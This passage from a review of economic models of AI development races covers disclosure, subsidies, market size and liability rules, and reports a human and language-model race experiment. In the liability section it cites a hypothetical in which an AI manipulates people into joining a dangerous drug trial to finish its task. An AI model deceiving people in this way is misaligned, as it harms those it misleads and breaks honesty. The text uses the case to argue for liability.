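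Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let an outside evaluator, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), track their internal progress. Such openness helps in their model, but it does harm in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when states are in a decisive race. Those states choose their precautions only once, so information about a rival can only change how tempted they are to cut precautions. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same information to enforce restraint. Openness is therefore more useful if it comes with an agreement to slow down, and riskier if it only reveals to close rivals how close they are.

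### Warnings that reveal progress

A developer can also reveal its progress by warning of a danger. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model in which a truthful warning helps defenders but may also prompt a rival to speed up.

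In the model, a laboratory may find proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. Publishing the proof lets defenders fix the weakness. The proof does not directly reveal the laboratory's wider progress, but advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival can infer that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with proof are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up if it believes the chance that it faces an advanced laboratory is above 60%. If it speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1. Publishing a warning raises the laboratory's payoff by 4, while preparing it lowers the payoff by between 0 and 12.

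If the rival never sped up after a warning, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would benefit from speeding up. If it always sped up, advanced laboratories would mostly stay silent, so only 44% of warnings would come from them and the rival would not benefit from speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Among laboratories with proof, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish it, so exactly 60% of the laboratories that issue warnings are advanced.

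Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, and each pursuit raises it by four. Warnings therefore reduce the risk as long as the rival pursues after fewer than 75% of them. In the example, they lower the overall chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. The effect is small because few projects find a danger, and few of the projects that find one publish it.

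Treating all laboratories as average would reverse this result. If every laboratory lost the average of 2.4 from pursuit, advanced ones would be no more likely than others to stay silent. The rival would then pursue after every warning, only 13% of laboratories with proof would publish it, and warnings would raise the chance of an accident by 0.027 percentage points.

Paying laboratories to publish warnings can raise the risk of an accident. If a larger reward raises the benefit of a warning from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident is 0.077 of a point higher than with no warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works much better. With the benefit at 4, a slightly less effective confidential channel cuts pursuit after public warnings from 61% to 8% and makes the total reduction in accident risk more than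 six times as large.

Ding also shows that warnings always reduce the risk if a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, because it wouldn't accept being pursued unless the warning did more good than harm. But a company that also wants publicity, the motive OpenAI's chief executive was suggesting, might publish even if the warning did more harm than good.

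There is little direct evidence on how rivals respond to warnings. Ding says that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. He cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. This suggests companies react quickly to news of a rival's progress, though this news wasn't a safety warning.

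### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race with known positions. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), far more than anyone could earn in a single round.

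The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 90%, a winner who had been unsafe in every round had a one in ten chance of keeping the money.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would act more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that their attitude to risk would affect how often they chose the unsafe option. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time with a 10% maximum, 55.8% with 60% and 56.4% with 90%. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that the first results didn't match their model, and it differed from each of the other groups by an amount that was only just statistically significant.

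The paper's evidence is weaker than its title, which says that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was ahead was associated with 21% to 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, and even the larger estimate was barely statistically significant. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to make another. Simpler analyses that don't separate these situations showed no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

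The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could act unsafely without risking one. But a real company in second place can still cause a disaster.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, while people used all eleven that the researchers identified. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with about half of its games fitting none of the eleven.

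The models also responded differently to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time in any position unless its instructions gave it an attitude to risk. When GPT-5-nano's instructions described it as a risk-taker, it was unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues point out that this reversal may be mechanical, because unsafe choices put players in front. The same problem makes the human results hard to interpret.

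These choices don't reveal much about the models' judgment. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Changing the instructions from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, while people's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants in this game, and there is even less reason to use them to predict what companies will do.

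### From players to companies

An experiment like this can show whether people respond to incentives in the way a model assumes. The strongest result from human players is that they tend to answer an unsafe move with one of their own, which makes it more plausible that a careless developer could make its rivals careless. But the experiment can't show how large the effect would be among companies. Players make each decision in under two minutes, while a company's board, engineers and lawyers may take months. Players could also see each other's progress, while a company usually has to guess how far ahead its rivals are.

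The players also risked only a few pounds of their own money, and nobody else's. A more informative experiment would have small teams make the decisions, hide some of each team's progress from the others, and let unsafe choices cost a bystander money.

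## Safety investment: who spends on safety and whom to support

A government that wants safer AI could give a developer money or cheap computing power, but this would also help the developer compete. The effect on risk depends partly on the productivity of safety spending (how much each extra unit of spending lowers the chance of disaster) and on the safety tax (how much performance a developer gives up for a given gain in safety). A company that uses a tenth of its computing power for safety tests faces a high safety tax if that tenth would have put it ahead of its rivals, but little or none if customers would have refused to buy an untested model.

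Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet on how well these work in the long term.

### A model of the safety tax

Jensen and colleagues, who take the term "safety tax" from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, model developers that buy computing power at a price r per unit. Each developer uses an amount Y to improve performance and an amount X to improve safety. Its performance is p = BYᵝ, and its safety is

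s = AXᵅ/pᶿ.

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B are the productivity of spending on safety and on performance, respectively. The exponents α and β determine how quickly returns diminish. If both exponents are 0.5, a developer has to quadruple its spending to double the result.

The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. A negative θ means that better systems are easier to make safe.

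Developer i wins with a probability equal to its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and a disaster costs the developer d. With independent risks, its expected payoff is

(chance of no disaster) × (its chance of winning) − (chance of disaster) × d − r(X + Y).

The formula for performance has some support, since neural networks' performance has tended to grow with computing power in roughly this way. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that much less research has examined how safety grows with computing power.

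### Cheaper computing for everyone, or for one

Their first claim is that when developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is above α/β. This is because multiplying all spending by c multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are four to one, and developers respond to cheaper computing by doubling their spending on both performance and safety. With no safety tax (θ = 0), the odds improve to 5.7 to one. With θ = 2, they fall to 2.8 to one, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes.

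The second claim is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes. A developer with an overwhelming advantage no longer has to compete for the lead, so it can spend its cheap computing on safety. A smaller subsidy may only make the developer compete harder.

The table applies the model to two otherwise identical developers with independent risks, α = β = 0.5 and d = 0.5. The value of A differs between the columns so that both start with a 14.4% chance of disaster.

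| Price of computing | No safety tax (θ = 0) | Steep safety tax (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Double for both | 17.9% | 12.8% |
| Normal for both | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Half for both | 11.5% | 15.8% |
| Half for one | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| A tenth for one | 11.1% | 14.9% |
| A hundredth for one | 10.0% | 12.9% |

With a steep safety tax, even a 90% discount for one developer leaves the risk slightly higher than no discount does. A 99% discount lowers the risk by only 1.5 percentage points. Doubling the price for both developers lowers it as much and costs the government nothing.

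The equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer find the Nash equilibrium for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They call the results "robust observations" because they haven't proved them mathematically, and exceptions are possible. The middle column shows an exception to the second claim, which fails when the risks are independent and there is no safety tax. If one developer got its computing for free, the risk would still be 9.1%, because the other developer could cause a disaster without winning and would have no new reason to prevent one. With a safety tax (a positive θ), the losing developer gives up on performance, and its weak system becomes easy to make safe.

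Jensen and colleagues acknowledge another limit. The prize in their model is fixed, so a developer that is far ahead gains almost nothing from better performance. A real company might keep improving performance even without a close rival, because a better AI model earns more money.

### Helping the stronger or the weaker developer

The third claim is about whom to support when one developer gets more performance than its rival from the same computing power. When the safety tax is high, it is better to help the stronger developer, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it, while a closer race would tempt both to skimp on safety. When the safety tax is low and risks are independent, it is better to help the weaker developer, because both are then willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to spend less on it.

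If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to support the stronger developer whenever θ is above −1, that is, unless better performance makes safety much easier.

"Better" here means better than giving the same subsidy to the other developer. The better choice may still be worse than giving no subsidy. In Jensen and colleagues' illustration, one developer is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price of computing. At moderately high values of θ, subsidizing only the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing only the less productive one, both or neither. At the highest values, subsidizing neither is safest.

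### Two meanings of "safety-conscious"

Jensen and colleagues find that whether a government should support the more safety-conscious developer depends on why that developer is more safety-conscious. It may think that safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means that it believes A is low. Or it may agree with its rival about A but have more to lose from a disaster, which means a higher d.

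Their fourth claim is that if only the winner can cause a disaster, and the two developers disagree widely about how hard safety is, it is better to help the one that thinks it is harder. Suppose α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, d = 0 and the true value of A is 10. One developer knows this, while the other thinks A is 100. Without a subsidy, the chance of disaster is 20.7%. Halving the price of computing for the developer that knows the true value lowers the chance to 19.8%, while halving it for the other raises the chance to 21.1%.

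The optimist thinks it is already nearly safe, so it sees little reason to spend more on precautions. Helping the realist also makes the safer developer more likely to win, but this benefit disappears if the loser can cause a disaster too. The claim doesn't hold for independent risks.

The advice is also unreliable when the disagreement is small. If the optimist thinks A is 12 instead of 100, the risks under the two subsidies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For some other values of θ, Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate disagreement makes it safer to help the optimist.

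The results often reverse when developers differ in how much they fear disaster. The next table assumes independent risks and uses the same values as the earlier one, except that one developer loses 1 in a disaster and the other loses 0.5.

| Who pays half price | No safety tax (θ = 0) | Steep safety tax (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| The more fearful developer | 12.4% | 13.2% |
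| The less fearful developer | 12.0% | 13.0% |

In both columns, subsidizing the more fearful developer is worse than subsidizing the less fearful one. With no safety tax, this is mainly because the more fearful developer already spends more on safety, so further spending achieves less. With a steep tax, subsidizing the more fearful developer raises its own risk of causing a disaster from 5.7% to 6.1% and its rival's from 7.3% to 7.6%. Subsidizing the less fearful developer raises that developer's risk from 7.3% to 7.7%, but raises the more fearful one's only from 5.7% to 5.8%, because the more fearful developer is less willing to give up safety to keep pace when it is left behind.

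This isn't a general rule either. Jensen and colleagues find cases with a steep safety tax where it is better to help the more fearful developer, for example when safety spending is very productive. The differences in these examples are also small, but the examples do show that a government can't choose well based only on which developer worries more. A less fearful developer knows how dangerous its system is and will put some of the extra computing into safety, while an extreme optimist will put nearly all of it into performance.

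A government may also find it hard to tell how much a developer worries. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experimental race, people's first moves predicted their later play somewhat better than their measured taste for risk did. Those who began with an unsafe move were more likely to make unsafe moves later, although this effect was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. If companies behave like these participants, their past conduct should be a better guide to their future conduct than their stated attitudes.

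### Support that comes with conditions

A government could avoid some of these problems by attaching conditions to its support. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper computing in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

A commitment to safety spending can still leave developers free to race. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three companies each put 5% of their computing power into safety and 50% into research that makes their models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, the companies put the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6%. Adding a common limit on that research would lower it to 4.1%.

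Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that it could lower the risk but wouldn't slow the race. The size of the effect is uncertain because companies in the model get no income from customers while they race. Real companies need that income, so they would probably respond less strongly.

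Governments could also pay for safety research that every developer can use. This helps in Gan's model too, but the companies again respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. When safety research yields 25% more knowledge, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can slow down together, faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety knowledge, all-out racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

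### Crowded markets and public projects

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms means more spending on speed and less on safety. A firm expects to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of disaster is so high that a firm expects to lose even if it gets there first, but it races anyway because a rival's disaster would hit it too. If success would benefit a firm as much as a disaster would harm it, the firm would expect to lose once the chance of disaster passed 50%.

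The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of competing firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make a disaster less likely when the technology arrives, because firms have enough for both speed and safety. It makes a disaster more likely in a crowded market. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, Dziuda therefore suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

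In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheaper computing depends on the technology, while in this model it depends on the number of firms. A government considering a subsidy needs to know both. Counting the firms would be easier than measuring θ, but neither model gives the critical number for today's industry.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances. A publicly funded developer that put safety first could reach artificial general intelligence more safely and encourage private firms to be more careful. Jensen and colleagues' second claim is a further argument for a public project with enormous resources, which could stay ahead without neglecting safety. Their warnings about supporting safety-conscious developers may not apply to such a project, because the warnings concern developers that value safety only as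 a means of winning. But the benefit depends on how rivals respond, as it does when a careful private company joins the race.

In Gan's model, if one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only when the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what a company would be worth without it, where N is the number of companies. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. With two companies, the other always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times a company's value without it, and with five, more than 15 times.

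Rivals are therefore less likely to follow a cautious company's example when many companies compete. The condition applies to an existing company that slows down slightly, not to a new public project, and a larger slowdown can have a different effect. For example, with three companies and a prize exactly at the threshold, rivals don't react to a slight slowdown but slow down somewhat in response to a large one.

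Companies may also welcome rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita points out that an executive who calls for regulation may be acting out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with competitors.

### Does another developer make the race safer?

The models give conflicting results on how the number of developers affects the chance of disaster. The table shows that chance in three of the models, using α = 3 and the best equilibrium for Polborn's.

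| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public (e = 1, µ = 1.5) | 52% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities private (e = 0.5, µ = 5) | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Polborn, highest prize value 0.1 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Polborn, highest prize value 10 | 56% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Gan, illustrative scenario | 53% | 75% | 81% | 81% |

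In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team can raise or lower the risk. When capabilities are public, a new team tends to shrink the gap between the best team and the runner-up, so the winner takes less care. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. If capability also matters much more to winning than dropping precautions does, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

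Polborn's two rows differ only in how much the most eager developer values winning. An extra rival discourages recklessness because it makes a slight edge less likely to win. But the rival also leaves the developer with less to lose, because the developer is less likely to win the prize.

More rivals make the race safer if the developer cares mainly about surviving, but they can make it more dangerous if the developer cares mainly about the prize. A third developer lowers the risk only if the highest prize value is below 1, a fourth only if it is below 5, and a fifth only if it is below 11. With a prize value of 10, the risk therefore rises with the third and fourth developers and starts to fall with the fifth.

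*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that care only about their profits. As in Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. A firm that stops developing cannot restart, and a disaster ends all profits. If two competitors can see each other stop, they advance at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it assumed its rival had already stopped.

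That upper limit also exists with more than two firms. Suppose each firm's profit is its share of a market, and a small technical advance raises its odds against each rival by a fraction a. When n firms have equal shares, the advance raises a firm's profit by a fraction a(1 − 1/n), which is half of a with two firms and four-fifths of a with five. With more rivals, firms may therefore accept more danger before they stop. Unlike Polborn's developers, they stand to lose only their profit, which shrinks as rivals join.

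The companies in Gan's model also lose only their own stake. If the danger from each company's research stays fixed as the industry grows, the pressure to race is highest when there are three companies, but each new company still adds danger of its own.

Competition can make firms release AI too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with a pair that maximizes its joint profit. Each firm can release its AI immediately or test it first, and a release reveals whether the AI is safe. Competing firms release too early when being first is a large advantage and their technologies are similar. Similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, and a head start over a rival is valuable when both are safe.

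When tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release its AI and reveal the danger. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms' combined profits would be higher if both released early. The public might still prefer the delay, since it bears harm that the firms don't pay for. The model lets firms withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so this result has little bearing on irreversible disasters.

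Most of these comparisons cover only the number of developers, not which one joins or leaves. In Polborn's model, the two cautious developers and the eager one together face a 6.1% risk. That risk rises to 6.7% if a merger removes one of the cautious developers, but falls to 0.7% if a cautious developer buys the eager one and keeps its own priorities.

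## Responsibility: liability, ability to pay and the division of blame

Developers also differ in how much of a disaster's cost they would have to pay. This depends on legal responsibility, which can differ from causal and moral responsibility. A developer is causally responsible for a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without its choices. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame, for instance because it ignored a danger it knew about. It is legally responsible if a court would make it pay.

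Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly and releases it, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a power grid. The developer's decision to release the model was one cause of the blackout, but most people would mainly blame the criminal. Under English law, the developer would probably owe nothing. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an expert panel called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have prevented. The panel adds that the more general-purpose the AI is, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

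The accident illustration has no separate term for moral blame, so blame affects precautions only if it makes the developer care more or lose something, such as staff or customers. Those effects may not be enough if the actors judged responsible face competitive pressure against precaution, a situation consistent with the ratings that 272 experts gave in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

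If one developer releases a model, another removes its safeguards, and the harm required both steps, each developer is a cause of all of the harm. Their shares of causal responsibility can therefore add up to more than 100%, but their payments have to add up to the victims' loss, so a court needs some other rule for dividing the payments.

### When a developer can't pay

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Both rules deter a developer too little if it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause.

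Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $400 billion in harm, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces expected harm by $2 billion, so a social planner would take it. The table shows how much it reduces the developer's expected liability.

| Developer's assets | Most it could pay | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
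| $800 billion | $400 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| $402.5 billion (the average) | $400 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |

Under both rules, the developer with $800 billion takes the precaution and the one with $5 billion does not. A model that gave both developers the average assets would predict that both take it, and would put their combined expected harm at $4 billion instead of the actual $6 billion. Higher damages wouldn't make the smaller developer take the precaution, because it already stands to lose everything it has.

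The precaution saves a developer more under negligence than under strict liability, because a developer that takes it owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway. A developer needs $20 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself under strict liability, but only $10 billion under negligence. A weakness of negligence is that a court has to know which precautions were reasonable.

### Combining liability with safety rules

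A safety rule can constrain a judgment-proof developer, because the developer has to comply before anything goes wrong. But regulators often can't tell how dangerous each developer is, so they may have to set one standard for all. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and safety rules when injurers (the parties that might cause accidents) differ in the harm they could do.

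Each injurer knows its own potential harm, h, which lies between a and b. The regulator knows only how h varies across the group. All injurers have the same assets, y, and the same probability, q, that victims sue them after an accident. Let x\*(h) be the care that a planner would want from an injurer with potential harm h. Shavell's results are as follows:

- Under liability alone, an injurer takes the care that a planner would want if the harm were q times h or q times y, whichever is smaller. This is too little care if q is below 1 or h is above y.
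- Under a safety rule alone, the best standard is x\*(average h). It is too strict for injurers that are less dangerous than average and too lax for those that are more dangerous.
- A rule is better than liability if q or y is low enough. It is also better if liability gives the average injurer too little incentive and potential harms are similar enough. Otherwise, liability is better.
- If q is 1 and y is at least b, liability alone is ideal.
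- If liability is weaker than that, but not too weak, it is best to use both. The standard should then be below x\*(average h) but above x\*(a), the care appropriate for the least dangerous injurer. It is sufficient for this result that liability alone would lead the most dangerous injurer to take more care than x\*(average h).
- If q or y is very low, a rule alone is best, because no injurer would do more than the rule requires.

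If all injurers were equally dangerous, the regulator could set exactly the right standard and would not need liability. A model that assumes identical developers therefore makes safety rules look better than they are.

The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives an example in which potential harm is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000. A planner would want the least dangerous injurer to spend about $69 on care and the most dangerous about $92. Without liability, the best standard requires spending $86.12 on care.

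| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Best policy | Standard | Injurers the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Both | $70 | Potential harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Both | $76 | Potential harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Rule alone | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, the regulator can relax the standard for the least dangerous injurers because liability makes the others exceed it. For AI, this suggests that a legal minimum can be fairly low if the more dangerous developers can pay for most of the harm they might do, but not if they can't.

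Shavell also considers a case where the regulator understands the danger better than the injurers do. In a version of the first row where injurers expect an extra $10,000 of harm, the best standard is $70 if they are right and $81 if the extra harm is really $20,000. No standard is necessary if there is no extra harm. Liability, like a tax, is weaker when developers underestimate the danger.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's argument for combining liability with regulation depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If victims sue only half the time, courts could double the damages, and if victims sue with probability q, courts could multiply damages by 1/q. Schmitz proves that with this correction, if all injurers are equally wealthy, combining the two is never better than using the better one alone. Regulation alone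 is best if injurers' wealth is below a threshold, which is less than the average harm divided by q. Otherwise, liability alone is best.

Liability already leads every injurer that can pay to take the right amount of care. Adding a low standard would only force the least dangerous injurers to take too much care. A standard high enough to affect injurers that can't pay would leave liability with no further effect on care.

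If wealth varies, however, there can be a reason to use both. Schmitz considers a poorer and a richer group, and assumes that wealth has no effect on how much harm an injurer might do. Using both policies is better than using either alone if three conditions hold:

- The poorer injurers' wealth is below the threshold.
- The richer injurers' wealth is above the average harm divided by q.
- Poorer injurers make up a large enough share of the total.

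The best standard is then lower than it would be without liability. Suppose potential harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and victims always sue. Half the injurers have wealth of 10 and half have 100. An injurer that takes care x, between 0 and 1, spends 50x² on precautions and has an accident with probability 1 − x. The table shows the average cost of precautions and harm per injurer.

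| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | 39.4 |
| Standard of 0.5 alone | 37.5 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.41 | 36.2 |
| Standard of 0.5 for the poor, liability for the rich | 35.4 |
| Planner's choice for each injurer | 33.3 |

In a model where every injurer has the average wealth of 55, liability alone is the best policy, with a predicted cost of 34.9, but in the actual mixed group it is the most expensive policy in the table.

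Schmitz points out that the approach in the fourth row is better than using both policies on everyone, but he adds that stricter rules for the poor might be unacceptable. That concern seems weaker for AI companies, since a company could avoid the stricter rules by showing that it can pay. His assumption about wealth is also doubtful for AI. The most capable models are expensive to build, so the richest developers may also be the most dangerous.

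### Charging for disasters too large to compensate

Some AI disasters would be too large for any developer to pay for. Chen and Hua (2026), in *The Economic Journal*, study AI products that cause ordinary accidents but also carry an extreme risk for which full liability is impractical. They find that making developers pay damages that exceed the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy.

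Suppose each extra unit of autonomy adds $2 of expected ordinary harm and $1 of expected extreme harm for which no court could collect damages. If courts set damages at 1.5 times the ordinary harm, the developer pays the full $3 in expectation. The extra damages also reward research that makes the product safer in general, because fewer ordinary accidents mean smaller payments. They don't reward research that reduces only the extreme risk, because it doesn't lower the developer's payments.

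Higher damages may discourage research, but Chen and Hua argue that society can still gain overall because they also reduce the AI's excessive autonomy. They accept that liability can't produce the best outcome when research targets only the extreme risk, and conclude that regulations limiting that risk can work better.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a similar proposal for uninsurable risks. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a company whose AI does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe should also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. In the article's example, an AI struggles to recruit people honestly for a dangerous drug trial, so it manipulates them into joining. The victims' losses might be modest, but the incident would show that the company had released a system that would deceive people to finish a task.

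Punitive damages for smaller accidents could influence the $5 billion developer, because these accidents are more common than catastrophes. Suppose the $100 million precaution also halves the chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, from 20% to 10%. Without the precaution, damages of $20 billion per accident would amount to $4 billion in expected damages, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The developer could pay only $5 billion of the $20 billion, but the precaution would still reduce its expected payments by $500 million, five times the precaution's cost.

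This works only if there are smaller accidents that resemble catastrophes, and if courts can estimate how close an accident came to being much worse. It also gives companies another reason to hide their accidents. A defender could reply that ordinary damages put no price on a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, so even a rough estimate is an improvement. That reply is convincing when a system has plainly deceived people, but less so for a disaster without precedent.

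### Making rivals or insurers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a leading AI company can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could approximate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

If the $5 billion developer caused $400 billion in harm, its $800 billion rival would owe the remaining $395 billion. The smaller developer's precaution would therefore save the rival almost $2 billion in expected liability, so the rival could profitably pay for it. A model that gave both developers the average assets would not show this incentive, because each could pay its own damages and the rule would appear to have no effect.

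The smaller developer itself still saves only $25 million, so the plan depends on its rival being able to monitor and influence it. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share safety tools and perhaps insure one another. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law to remove doubts about whether they may cooperate this way.

One worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make a company use up its own assets before the others pay anything. The smaller developer would then lose its whole $5 billion, as it would under ordinary liability. He adds that judgment-proof companies already create moral hazard at the public's expense, and that his plan would give their rivals a reason to restrain them.

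The payment formula seems weaker than this answer. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a large, careful developer might owe more than a small, careless one. Some disasters would also cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Insurance could also make a judgment-proof developer more careful. If the $5 billion developer had to insure itself against the full $400 billion, a fair premium would be $4 billion without the precaution and $2 billion with it. With its own $5 billion also at stake, the developer would need only a little more than $15 billion of insurance for the precaution to pay for itself. This would work only if the insurer checked that the developer had taken the precaution and lowered the premium accordingly.

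In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance can be especially good at reducing catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a product's buyers, because market pressure does little to prevent them. He recommends a law that requires insurance for catastrophic risks and encourages the leading developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. The law would bar them from using "pure captives", insurers that a company owns and that cover only its own risks. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it didn't fund the research.

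Critics of this approach point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout replies that insurers can limit moral hazard with deductibles, inspections, risk-based premiums and refusals to insure. A single specialized insurer would also have no competitors to undercut. Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened is a harder problem. Trout looks for lessons in how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks, but each of those risks has a longer record than advanced AI.

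### A strict-liability bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, published a model bill for American states. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues that developers of the most powerful AI should face the same strict liability as people who carry on other extremely dangerous activities.

The bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, covers developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. They would be strictly liable if their AI killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. If several such developers helped develop the model, victims could collect full damages from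 any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others.

Many people would object to making a developer pay for crimes that it took reasonable care to prevent. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from lawsuits over harm caused by users' misuse. A milder option is for courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care unless the victims prove otherwise.

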